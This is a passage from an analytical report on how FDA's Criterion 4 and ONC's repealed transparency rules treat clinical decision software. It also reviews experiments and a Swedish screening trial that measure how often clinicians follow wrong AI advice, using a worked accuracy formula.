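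FDA also argues that urgency increases automation bias, but it cites only a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings, which is weak support for a claim about clinicians. Its argument about lack of time does not depend on that evidence.

Two of FDA's example programs involve digoxin, a heart drug whose poisonous dose is not far above its effective dose. A program that flags low potassium when a doctor orders digoxin can be exempt. A program that uses the patient's symptoms, earlier diagnosis and blood digoxin level to estimate the likelihood of poisoning, and indicates an antidote, fails both Criterion 3 and Criterion 4. This difference seems reasonable because the doctor can confirm low potassium from one laboratory result, whereas judging whether a patient is poisoned means combining several findings while the patient may be in danger.

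Whether a clinician can check a recommendation depends on both the time available and the time the check takes, but FDA's rule considers only how long the decision can wait. An urgent alert that displays one abnormal laboratory value might take ten seconds to confirm. A recommendation about long-term treatment might rest on 30 clinical studies, which no doctor could read during an appointment. FDA can therefore deny the exemption to a tool that is easy to check and allow it for one that clinicians will hardly ever have time to check. The rule's main advantage, as with intended use, is that a developer can apply it before selling the tool.

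### Automation bias in the 2026 guidance

In 2022 FDA considered urgency and the level of software automation under Criterion 3, as Mondaq's *Developers Take Note* explains. The law firm Goodwin (2022) called this a significant expansion of that criterion. In 2026 FDA moved both factors to Criterion 4. FDA's slides for its March briefing state that urgency no longer counts under Criterion 3 but is "still a consideration" under Criterion 4. FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the end of its discussion of Criterion 4, and Cooley correctly told its clients about the move. Some law-firm summaries wrongly reported that FDA had removed the passage.

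Automation bias fits better under Criterion 4, because both concern whether clinicians examine a recommendation. The move also prevents urgent tools from benefiting from FDA's leniency towards single recommendations, which covers only failures of Criterion 3.

FDA has not explained what it means by the level of automation, or how much is too much. Every example it gives of failing Criterion 4 involves either an urgent decision or missing information. A developer therefore cannot tell whether a program that fills in a prescription for a doctor to sign is more likely to fail than one that displays the same recommendation as text.

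FDA's reasoning also has a gap. The agency says its understanding of automation bias informs its view that clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation. But a biased clinician may accept a recommendation without reading an explanation that is one click away. Disclosure makes a check possible, but it addresses automation bias only if clinicians use the information.

### Whether a neural network can meet Criterion 4

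A neural network produces its output by combining the input data with numerical weights, which it acquires during training on many examples. Large networks have millions or billions of weights. One argument holds that software built on such a network can never be exempt:

1. Software meets Criterion 4 only if its maker intends clinicians to be able to review the basis for its recommendations, and a maker cannot seriously intend what it knows to be impossible.
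2. The basis for a recommendation is the process that produced it.
3. In a large neural network, that process is a calculation with a vast number of weights, which do not individually correspond to medical reasons.
4. A clinician could not review such a calculation even with access to every weight.
5. Software that relies on a large neural network for its recommendations therefore fails Criterion 4.

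FDA in effect rejects the second premise. It names AI and machine learning techniques among the approaches a developer might summarise, and it did not object to the mammography tool merely because its algorithm learned from data. In FDA's view, the basis for a recommendation includes the data, validation results and key variables, all of which a developer can describe without tracing the calculation.

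The third premise also does not apply to every product that contains a network. A program might use one only to find diagnoses and test results in a doctor's notes, and then apply a published guideline to them. The clinician could check the extracted facts against the notes and then apply the guideline themselves.

The argument is harder to answer when a network produces a recommendation directly from a patient's whole record. The developer can describe the training data and report how well the network performs. But to name the key variables, the developer usually needs a second technique to estimate which inputs mattered, and the estimate may not match what the network did. Whether such explanations help clinicians has to be tested experimentally. The argument is a reasonable reading of the statute, since Congress asked for the basis of the recommendations, not evidence about the software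 as a whole.

Defenders of complex software can reply that clinicians already use drugs and laboratory tests whose workings they cannot inspect. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they act on a potassium result without examining the laboratory's analyser. They rely on evidence that the drug or test generally works, and on knowing when it might be unreliable for a particular patient.

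The comparison with drugs and lab tests shows that good care does not require understanding every mechanism, but it is a poor argument for exempting opaque software from FDA oversight. New drugs need FDA approval before sale, and software that turns an instrument's signal into a potassium result is a device under Criterion 1. Doctors can trust these products without understanding how they work partly because someone else has examined the evidence. The comparison therefore supports letting clinicians use opaque software that FDA oversees.

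Doctors also get feedback from drugs and tests that they may not get from software. They can repeat a surprising potassium test on a new blood sample, and they can see whether a patient's blood pressure falls after starting a drug. If they rerun a ten-year risk estimate with the same inputs, they would normally get the same number, whether it is right or wrong.

On FDA's reading, a neural network can meet Criterion 4 if its developer discloses enough. The clinician would then largely be judging whether the tool works in general. FDA's reviewers make that kind of judgment about devices, with more time and data than a doctor has between patients.

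### The federal transparency rule and its repeal

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which is in the same government department as FDA, also set out what clinicians should know about decision support. ONC certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors need certified systems to avoid Medicare payment cuts, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

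ONC's HTI-1 rule required developers of certified systems to provide "source attributes", or facts about where a decision-support tool came from and how it works. *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from the health technology association HIMSS, gives the deadline as 31 December 2024. The attributes included the tool's developer, funding source, any published work behind it, and whether it used data on demographics or social circumstances. They also included its output, intended use, unsuitable uses, and training and test data. Clinicians had to be able to open a plain-language description from within the record system. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged them to ask their managers and software suppliers to show them the source attributes.

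These requirements overlapped with FDA's recommendations under Criterion 4, but source attributes were a binding condition of certification, whereas FDA's disclosures are suggestions for developers who want their software to stay exempt. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) explains that, for predictive tools, including AI, the duty applied when a developer supplied them as part of a certified system. It did not depend on whether the tool was a device. Because the attributes described the tool and not its individual recommendations, a clinician could use them to judge whether a sepsis model worked in general, or to notice that a patient fell outside its intended use, but not to find out why it had raised an alarm about a particular patient.

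In December 2025, ONC proposed abolishing the decision-support requirements as part of HTI-5, a wider deregulation. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal and that the American Hospital Association asked it to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged.

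ONC published the final rule in October 2026. It removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, but it went ahead with the cuts to decision support. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) says that ONC removed every source-attribute requirement, both for predictive tools and for tools that apply published evidence. ONC also ended the requirement that developers manage the risks of predictive tools. These changes take effect on 28 December 2026.

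Part of ONC's justification, according to National Law Review, was that developers had reported little engagement from most clinical users. If that is accurate, Criterion 4 may have the same problem, because much of what FDA recommends is the same kind of background information. But the reports came from companies that bore the cost of the requirement, and the information could be useful even if few clinicians read it while treating patients. For example, a hospital committee might read it once, when choosing a tool, on behalf of hundreds of clinicians.

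Hospitals that still want the information will have to get it through their contracts. Developers still have a reason to provide some of it, because FDA did not change Criterion 4 when ONC withdrew its rule. A company that stops describing its training data and intended use may weaken its claim that its software is exempt.

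## How over-reliance is measured, and what experiments with clinicians found

Even when a developer discloses everything that FDA recommends, clinicians may follow the software when it is wrong. Researchers study how often this happens by giving clinicians cases with known answers, making some of the software's advice wrong, and recording what the clinicians decide. How often clinicians agree with the software is not enough to measure over-reliance, because the effect of agreeing depends on the software's accuracy.

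### A formula for accuracy with a tool

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Four numbers determine how often a clinician with a tool reaches the right answer:

- *a* is the tool's accuracy, meaning the share of cases it gets right.
- *c* is the clinician's accuracy without the tool.
- *g* is the share of her errors that she corrects when the tool is right.
- *h* is the share of her right answers that she abandons when the tool is wrong.

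A clinician with a low *g* under-relies on the tool, and one with a high *h* over-relies on it. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that the tool is no more likely to be wrong about the patients she gets wrong than about any others. Her final accuracy is then:

*c* + (1 − *c*)·*a*·*g* − *c*·(1 − *a*)·*h*

A clinician's accuracy with the tool equals her accuracy alone, plus the share of cases in which the tool leads her to correct an error, minus the share in which it leads her to abandon a right answer. The formula assumes that she keeps her answer whenever the tool agrees with it.

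The table shows this for 1,000 patients. Working alone, the clinician is right 80 per cent of the time. With the tool, she corrects 60 per cent of her errors when it is right and abandons 30 per cent of her right answers when it is wrong. The tool is right 90 per cent of the time in her current hospital but only 70 per cent in a new one, where the patients or the equipment differ.

| Patients out of 1,000 | Present hospital | New hospital |
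|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 560 |
| Only the tool right | 180 | 140 |
| Only the clinician right | 80 | 240 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 60 |
| Errors she corrects | 108 | 84 |
| Right answers she abandons | 24 | 72 |
| **Right answers with the tool** | **884** | **812** |
| Right answers if she always follows it | 900 | 700 |

Her habits are the same in both hospitals, but the tool's benefit to her falls from 84 patients to 12. If the tool's accuracy dropped below about 67 per cent, she would do better without it.

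In the present hospital she would also do better by always following the tool (full deference, with *g* and *h* both equal to 1). Her checking saves 56 patients from the tool's errors, but she rejects its correct advice for 72 others. In the new hospital, full deference would lose 112 right answers. She can't tell which policy is better without knowing how accurate the tool is on her own patients.

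If *g* and *h* are equal, the clinician accepts good and bad corrections equally often, and her gain over working alone is *g*·(*a* − *c*). She should then follow the tool every time if it is more accurate than she is, and ignore it if it is less accurate. Checking its advice can beat both of these policies only if *g* exceeds *h*, and even then it may not. In this hospital her *g* is twice her *h*, but she would need a *g* of about 0.69 to match the tool's accuracy.

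Real errors are often correlated. A faint fracture, for example, is hard for both the radiologist and the software. Suppose both are wrong about 60 of the hospital's patients instead of 20, although each is as accurate overall as before. The tool alone is then right about 140 patients and the clinician alone about 40. She corrects 84 errors and abandons 12 right answers, so she is right about 872 patients instead of 884. If she always deferred to the tool, she would still be right about 900. Correlation makes checking less valuable because she has fewer disagreements to resolve, and she has no disagreement to prompt a second look at the 60 patients whom both get wrong.

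The formula counts every error equally, although a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Researchers can deal with this by applying the formula separately to patients with and without the disease. Accuracy in the first group is sensitivity (the share of sick patients correctly identified), and accuracy in the second is specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared).

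### Randomised trials of wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors from a language model's mistakes. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. A random half received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Using ChatGPT was optional, but about 70 per cent of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

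Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians averaged 84.9 per cent with error-free advice and 73.3 per cent with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice. Since the flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, the drop in those cases was probably about twice the average.

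This is good evidence that trained doctors who are free to ignore a language model can still do worse because of its errors. The trial does not show how often they abandoned a right answer, because no group worked without ChatGPT. Some physicians would have misdiagnosed those cases without it, and for them the flawed advice merely failed to help. The trial was also small. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify*, lists an enrolment of 50, but the published results cover 44 participants.

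In 2026 the same group tested a remedy on 72 physicians, again with errors in three of six cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that physicians who also saw accuracy ratings for ChatGPT's advice scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone. Physicians' vulnerability to bad advice therefore depends partly on what information is shown with it.

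An experiment on sepsis treatment is relevant to FDA's 2022 argument that clinicians accept a single answer more readily than a list. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood pressure drugs for four to six difficult cases, with 14 to 16 possible plans for each patient. They randomly assigned each physician to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. They withheld the advice for one case per physician to measure unaided performance. Five specialists had already rated every plan, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that patient.

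| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three groups differed significantly from unaided physicians. Physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but not significantly better than those who saw options to consider. The result does not support the idea that a list protects clinicians from bad advice, and is slight evidence against it.

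Physicians who saw one recommendation chose exactly that plan in 26.8 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for unaided physicians. The increase was not significantly different for good and poor advice, which looks like over-reliance, though many physicians given poor advice chose a plan one step away from it, for example by accepting the recommended fluids and changing the drugs. These plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. One physician reported spending more time on a case because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

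Poor advice may plausibly have prompted physicians to think again, but this explanation comes from a secondary analysis and a few written comments. The experiment also used only six cases, and it used specialists' ratings as a substitute for patient outcomes.

The same researchers compared the software's recommendations with the treatment that 6,928 earlier patients had received. They estimated that the software's choices were better overall, but that this advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. These are the patients whose doctors most want advice, and a hospital that knew only the overall result would overestimate how well the software works for them.

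### Separating deference from shared errors

A clinician who gives the same wrong answer as the software may have deferred to it or made the same mistake independently. This distinction matters when interpreting *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which describes a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without an AI model. The model displayed a wrong diagnosis in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the model's in 93 of these.

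The 78 per cent rate of agreement with wrong advice overstates over-reliance, because in 81 of those 93 readings the pathologist had also been wrong without the model. In the other 12, a right diagnosis became wrong. Those 12 are 10 per cent of all 120 readings with wrong advice, but that figure understates the problem because it includes readings in which the pathologist had no right answer to lose. Pathologists had been right alone in at most 39 readings, so *h*, the share of those right diagnoses that became wrong, was at least 31 per cent. The same trial can therefore yield a rate of 78 per cent, 10 per cent or at least 31 per cent, depending on what the researcher counts.

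The trial's counts also imply that human and machine errors were strongly correlated. Without the model, pathologists were wrong in about 17 per cent of all readings, but in at least two-thirds of the readings where the model was wrong. Assistance still greatly improved accuracy overall, with 477 wrong diagnoses becoming right and 32 right ones becoming wrong.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured *g* and *h* directly. Forty-six physicians who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system, and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

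When a physician had been wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases, so *g* was 64 per cent. When the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician abandoned the right answer in 17 of 48 cases, so *h* was 35 per cent. Because *h* is based on only 48 cases, its true value could plausibly be anywhere between 22 and 49 per cent.

These results allow a test of the formula. CORA was right in 87.5 per cent of the 736 decisions. If CORA and the physicians erred independently, the formula predicts an assisted accuracy of 84.1 per cent. But both were wrong in 44 decisions, rather than the 27 expected under independence. Using the actual number of disagreements lowers the prediction to 83.4 per cent. The rest of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy comes from six cases in which a physician changed a right answer although CORA agreed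 with it. If the physicians had always adopted CORA's answer, their accuracy would have been 87.5 per cent, higher than they achieved by checking it.

They were more likely to switch when they thought at least one of the cited passages supported CORA's answer. In those cases they adopted right advice 77 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent when they saw no support, so *g* was higher. But *h* was higher too, because they abandoned their own right answers in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the comparison doesn't prove that the citations caused the switching. No group answered twice without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question a second time.

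### Mammograms and chest X-rays

AI software can also mislead clinicians by failing to mark an abnormality. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a pilot study from July 2026 in which ten readers examined mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71 per cent without the tool to 39 per cent with it. These were errors of omission, since the readers missed cancers that many of them had found without the tool.

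When the tool raised false alarms, however, readers did better with it than without it. For 14 healthy women whose mammograms it wrongly marked, specificity (the share of readings that correctly cleared them) rose from 21 per cent without the tool to 39 per cent with it. A study that tested only false alarms would therefore have missed the over-reliance. Readers possibly improved because the tool gave each mark a score, and they may have found a low score reassuring about a spot that already worried them.

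The pilot had few readers. All of them read without the tool first, so the tool's effect is hard to separate from the effect of seeing the cases again. The team also tracked the readers' eyes. With the tool, readers looked slightly less at images with missed cancers, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That difference seems too small to explain such a large drop in sensitivity.

A better-known mammography experiment dates from 2023. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested the ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* gives the results by experience:

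| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. However, the researchers did not compare these results with reading without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, and should not be treated as *h*.

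In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked whether doctors defer to AI in particular or to advice in general. They showed eight chest X-ray cases to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each case came with advice, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told a random half of the doctors that it came from an AI system and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

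Wrong advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount under both labels, even though radiologists gave lower quality ratings to advice they thought came from AI. Clinicians' stated trust in AI may therefore be a poor guide to their behavior. The experiment also suggests that part of what people call automation bias is an ordinary tendency to accept a diagnosis that somebody has already proposed.

Doctors varied widely in how they responded to wrong advice. About 28 per cent of the radiologists and 42 per cent of the other doctors gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received it, and Gaube and colleagues called them "susceptible". About 28 per cent of the radiologists and 17 per cent of the others rejected the wrong advice both times. Two cases are too few to classify a doctor with confidence. Nobody diagnosed the cases without advice, so a doctor who would have missed a small collapsed lung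 anyway also counts as susceptible.

Less expert readers also lost more accuracy from wrong AI feedback in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray interpretation. Incorrect feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points across all participants and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points across all participants. The Jabbour trial of deliberately biased AI, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, also found harm from wrong advice. This harm is consistent across studies, but its size varies greatly with the task and the reader.

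### Evidence that clinicians rely too little

Several experiments found under-reliance instead. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine to diagnose cases using conventional resources, with or without a language model. Access to the model did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, but the model alone scored higher than both groups.

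Poor questioning could also explain the result, as well as under-reliance. The doctors had to question the model themselves, and some may have done it too poorly to get a good answer. Later trials had better results. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews this research, describes a 2026 trial in which AI assistance improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether physicians consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion. But again, the physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

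In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied how radiologists combine their own reading of a chest X-ray with an AI prediction. They compared the radiologists' assessments with those of someone who weighed both sources correctly. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same image and its errors were correlated with theirs. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, a hospital should usually assign each case to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

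This conclusion follows the same logic as the formula. If the tool is more accurate than the clinician and she cannot tell its good advice from its bad, her involvement lowers accuracy. The conclusion also conflicts with the premise of Criterion 4 that the clinician's own check protects patients, which is true only where the clinician is good at spotting the tool's errors. But an average over many X-rays does not tell a hospital how accurate the AI will be on its own patients, and a clinician whose involvement causes a few wrong diagnoses at one hospital may prevent many at another.

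Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar pattern across many fields in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier experiments). People working with AI generally did better than people working alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. These losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. The combination tended to outperform both when the human alone was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

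That study's benchmark is demanding. In the worked example above, the clinician in her present hospital gets 884 patients right with the tool, up from 800 alone, but this would count as a failure in the meta-analysis because the tool alone gets 900. The comparison with unaided clinicians is more relevant for a hospital that would never let software decide alone. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a human and a machine will catch each other's mistakes.

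### A screening trial with real patients

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI-supported mammography on 105,934 women in an ordinary screening programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

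The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening met the researchers' standard of being no more than 20 per cent worse. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Radiologists also had 44 per cent less reading to do, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. (The headline is wrong about interval cancers, which were slightly fewer in the AI group.)

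MASAI is stronger evidence about benefit to patients than any of the experiments with test cases, because it involved real women and ordinary working conditions, and its outcome was cancer that had been missed. Over-reliance may have occurred, but it did not outweigh the benefits.

The trial is consistent with the finding that radiologists overlook cancers that AI fails to mark. Suppose software marks 90 of 100 cancers, and radiologists working alone would find 74 per cent of both the marked and the unmarked cancers. If the software raises detection to 85 per cent of the marked cancers and lowers it to 40 per cent of the unmarked ones, radiologists find about 80 of the 100 instead of 74. The software helps overall, but some women are worse off because radiologists miss cancers they would have found alone.

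The MASAI trial compared two ways of organising screening, and its published accuracy figures combine the effects of the software, the radiologists and the choice of one reader or two. The figures therefore do not show that radiologists were good at checking the AI. A hospital with different software or less experienced readers could get different results.

### From test cases to the clinic

Test cases contain far more wrong advice than most clinicians would see in practice. The advice was wrong in half the cases for Qazi's treatment group, in 30 per cent of the later cases in Dratsch's experiment and in a quarter of Gaube's, but in only 2.3 per cent of the assisted readings in the lung pathology trial. Researchers include many errors so that they can measure how clinicians respond. The total harm in such an experiment is a poor guide to the harm in a clinic, where *h* applies only to the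 few cases in which the tool is wrong and the clinician would have been right.

The experiments could also underestimate or overestimate *h* itself. A doctor who sees several bad recommendations in an hour may become suspicious, whereas one who has seen 500 good ones in a row may stop checking, so *h* could be higher in practice. But a doctor who clicks through invented cases on a website has no patient to worry about and cannot examine anyone, order another test or ask a colleague, so she might catch more errors on a ward.

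The timing of the advice matters too. Chanda's physicians had to commit to an answer before they saw CORA's, so the study could measure exactly who changed which answers. But many clinical tools show their advice immediately, and a doctor who sees it before thinking about the case may accept wrong advice without first reaching the right answer herself. To study conditions closer to practice, some researchers use simulated care. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes an experiment with 38 intensive care physicians in a physical simulation facility. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested a voice-based assistant during consultations with virtual patients.

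Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, think the problem lies deeper than unrealistic settings. They criticise the usual practice of judging decision support by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, for four reasons:

- Clinicians can accept part of a recommendation, or take an idea from it, so reliance is not a choice between yes and no.
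- A tool that clinicians consult carefully in an experiment may be useless on the ward, for example because its advice appears after they have already entered the order.
- The AI's task is often only part of the clinician's. A wrong AI diagnosis could still lead a doctor to order a test or an early follow-up visit that helps the patient.
- Clinicians may find other uses for the tool, such as explaining a decision to a patient or a colleague.

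The sepsis experiment that Sivaraman published with other colleagues a year later supports the objection about partial acceptance. A researcher who recorded only whether physicians followed the recommendation would have counted a plan close to it as a rejection and missed the main way physicians improved on poor advice. The formula has the same weakness because it allows only right or wrong answers to a yes-or-no question.

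The objections are weaker for decisions with only two outcomes. When a radiologist clears a woman whose cancer the radiologist would have found without the software, there is no partial acceptance to measure, and the software's other uses do not help that woman. *Over-Relying on Reliance* is also a short position paper with no new data. It asks researchers to consider measures of reliance in the context of the clinician's wider work, not to abandon them, and to measure how the AI supports the clinician's later tasks and final goals. That advice seems right for a treatment plan with many parts, but counting the correct answers that clinicians abandon remains the most direct test of whether their checks on the AI work.

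Hospitals cannot get that count by asking their staff. In a review of the ethics of automation in medicine, Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) describe a 2023 crossover study in which automation bias contributed to nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI. In interviews, the clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

For a sample of patients, a hospital could instead ask clinicians to record their own answer before seeing the software's, and later compare both with the confirmed diagnosis. The sample would need to be large. If the software were wrong as rarely as in the lung pathology trial, 1,000 cases would include about 23 wrong recommendations. If clinicians shared its errors as often as the pathologists in that trial did, their own first answers would be right in at most seven or eight of those 23 cases, and the hospital's estimate of *h* would be based only on those.

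## Why more complex tools are harder to check

How often clinicians follow wrong advice from software depends partly on how much time, information and skill they need to check it. They may catch an error that one laboratory result would reveal but miss one that would take half an hour to find. A common argument is that checking gets harder as software becomes more complex, until a tool sold as decision support makes the decisions in practice. But software can be complex in several ways, and they do not all make checking harder in the same way.

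### What makes a tool complex

If a tool draws on 60 facts from a patient's record, the clinician may have to confirm up to 60 facts, some of which a colleague entered years ago. The difficulty of checking depends on how many facts she has to look up, not how much data the computer processes. A chest X-ray may contain millions of pixels, but a radiologist takes them in by looking at the image.

When a tool's reasoning is opaque, the clinician cannot look for a faulty step between the facts and the recommendation, so she has to judge the recommendation itself. Janhonen and colleagues describe tools for planning hospital discharge that do not let clinicians see which data contributed to a recommendation.

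Open-ended output gives clinicians more to check. A risk score is one number, whereas a page of text may contain 30 statements, one of them wrong. The text also has no fixed contents, so if an item is missing, the clinician cannot tell whether the tool found it and left it out or never found it.

Some tools, especially those built on language models, can give different answers to the same request. A doctor who has checked one summary of a record has not checked the one her colleague generates an hour later. This variation can also help, because a doctor who sees two conflicting summaries knows that at least one needs a closer look.

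Updates after purchase make a clinician's experience with a tool less useful. A radiologist may learn over several months that her software tends to mark old scars as tumours, and discount those marks. If the supplier then changes the software, her habit may no longer fit its errors. Janhonen and colleagues consider tools with changing models and data more troubling than tools based on a fixed, validated body of evidence.

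A hospital may chain tools together, so that one program transcribes a consultation, a second summarises the transcript, and a third calculates a risk from the summary. If each step were right 95 per cent of the time, errors were independent and any error spoiled the result, the final number would be right only about 86 per cent of the time. A misheard diagnosis would also look like any other entry in the record by the time it reached the third program. Agentic systems, which carry out several steps on their own, make such chains longer.

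Four common kinds of tool differ widely on these features:

| | Drug-interaction alert | Points-based risk score | Deep-learning image reader | Language-model summary of a long record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to confirm | Two drugs | Perhaps five to ten facts | One scan | Up to hundreds of pages |
| Reasoning | A rule that the clinician can look up | Addition | Not readable | Not readable |
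| Output | One warning | One number | Marks or a score | Free text |
| Same answer when repeated | Yes | Yes | Usually | Not always |
| Effect of an update | Adds or removes rules | Changes the published points | May change which spots it marks | May change what it includes and how it errs |
| Place in a chain | Depends on an accurate drug list | Depends on accurate entries | May set the order in which radiologists read scans | May supply facts to other tools |

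### What checking each tool involves

A doctor can check an interaction alert in perhaps a minute by confirming that the patient takes both drugs and looking up the pair in a drug reference. Checking that the system has not missed an interaction is much harder, because a patient on eight drugs has 28 possible pairs and a patient on 12 has 66.

With a points-based score, the doctor can check the entries and add up the points herself. That shows whether the software calculated correctly, but not whether the patient's risk really is 12 per cent. Observing one patient can't settle that, because he will either have a heart attack or not. She can only judge whether the score works in general and whether it applies to him.

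The image reader is the most opaque of the three tools so far, but a radiologist may need only seconds to judge a spot it has marked. To find a tumour it has not marked, she has to read the whole scan, as she would have done without the tool. Family doctors without her training cannot make either check, however much time they have.

To check a summary of a 300-page record, the doctor would have to trace each statement to its source, which would take 15 minutes for 30 statements at 30 seconds each. Tracing the statements would not reveal an omission, such as a penicillin allergy that appears only on page 212. To find that, she would have to read or search the record, and she could search only for things she already thought might be there.

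For all these tools except the risk score, checking what the output contains takes much less work than checking what it leaves out. A developer can therefore make a tool look easy to check by making its positive findings easy to confirm, even though its omissions remain as hard to find as before.

### The argument from complexity to deference

The argument that complex tools end up making decisions has three premises and a conclusion:

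1. The more complex a tool is, the more it costs a clinician to check its output.
2. Clinicians have a fixed amount of time, so they check less as the cost rises.
3. Clinicians accept output that they have not checked.
4. A sufficiently complex tool therefore makes, in practice, the decisions it is supposed to support.

Janhonen and colleagues argue that if no human could assess all the factors behind a recommendation "within a reasonable clinical time frame", then "the actual result is decision substitution".

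This version of the argument sets too high a standard for checking a recommendation, as one of the paper's own examples shows. An algorithm recommends sending a patient home for physical therapy, although the patient cannot walk on level ground and lives in a building with stairs at the entrance and more inside. A nurse who asks about the patient's home can reject the recommendation without knowing anything about the algorithm. She only needs evidence that the recommendation is wrong, which may be much easier to get than an explanation of how the algorithm produced it.

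More complex tools tend to be harder to check, but not always. Engineers often assume that the two go together. Jung and Salado (2024), in *Exploring A Verification Complexity Framework*, report that the field has no agreed definition of verification complexity, but that most definitions tie it directly to the complexity of the system. However, the marks an AI image reader makes can be easier to judge than a risk score, even though the image reader's reasoning is far more complex. An argument about over-reliance is therefore stronger if it starts from how hard a tool's output is to check and treats complexity as one common cause of that difficulty.

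### Whether clinicians check less as the cost rises

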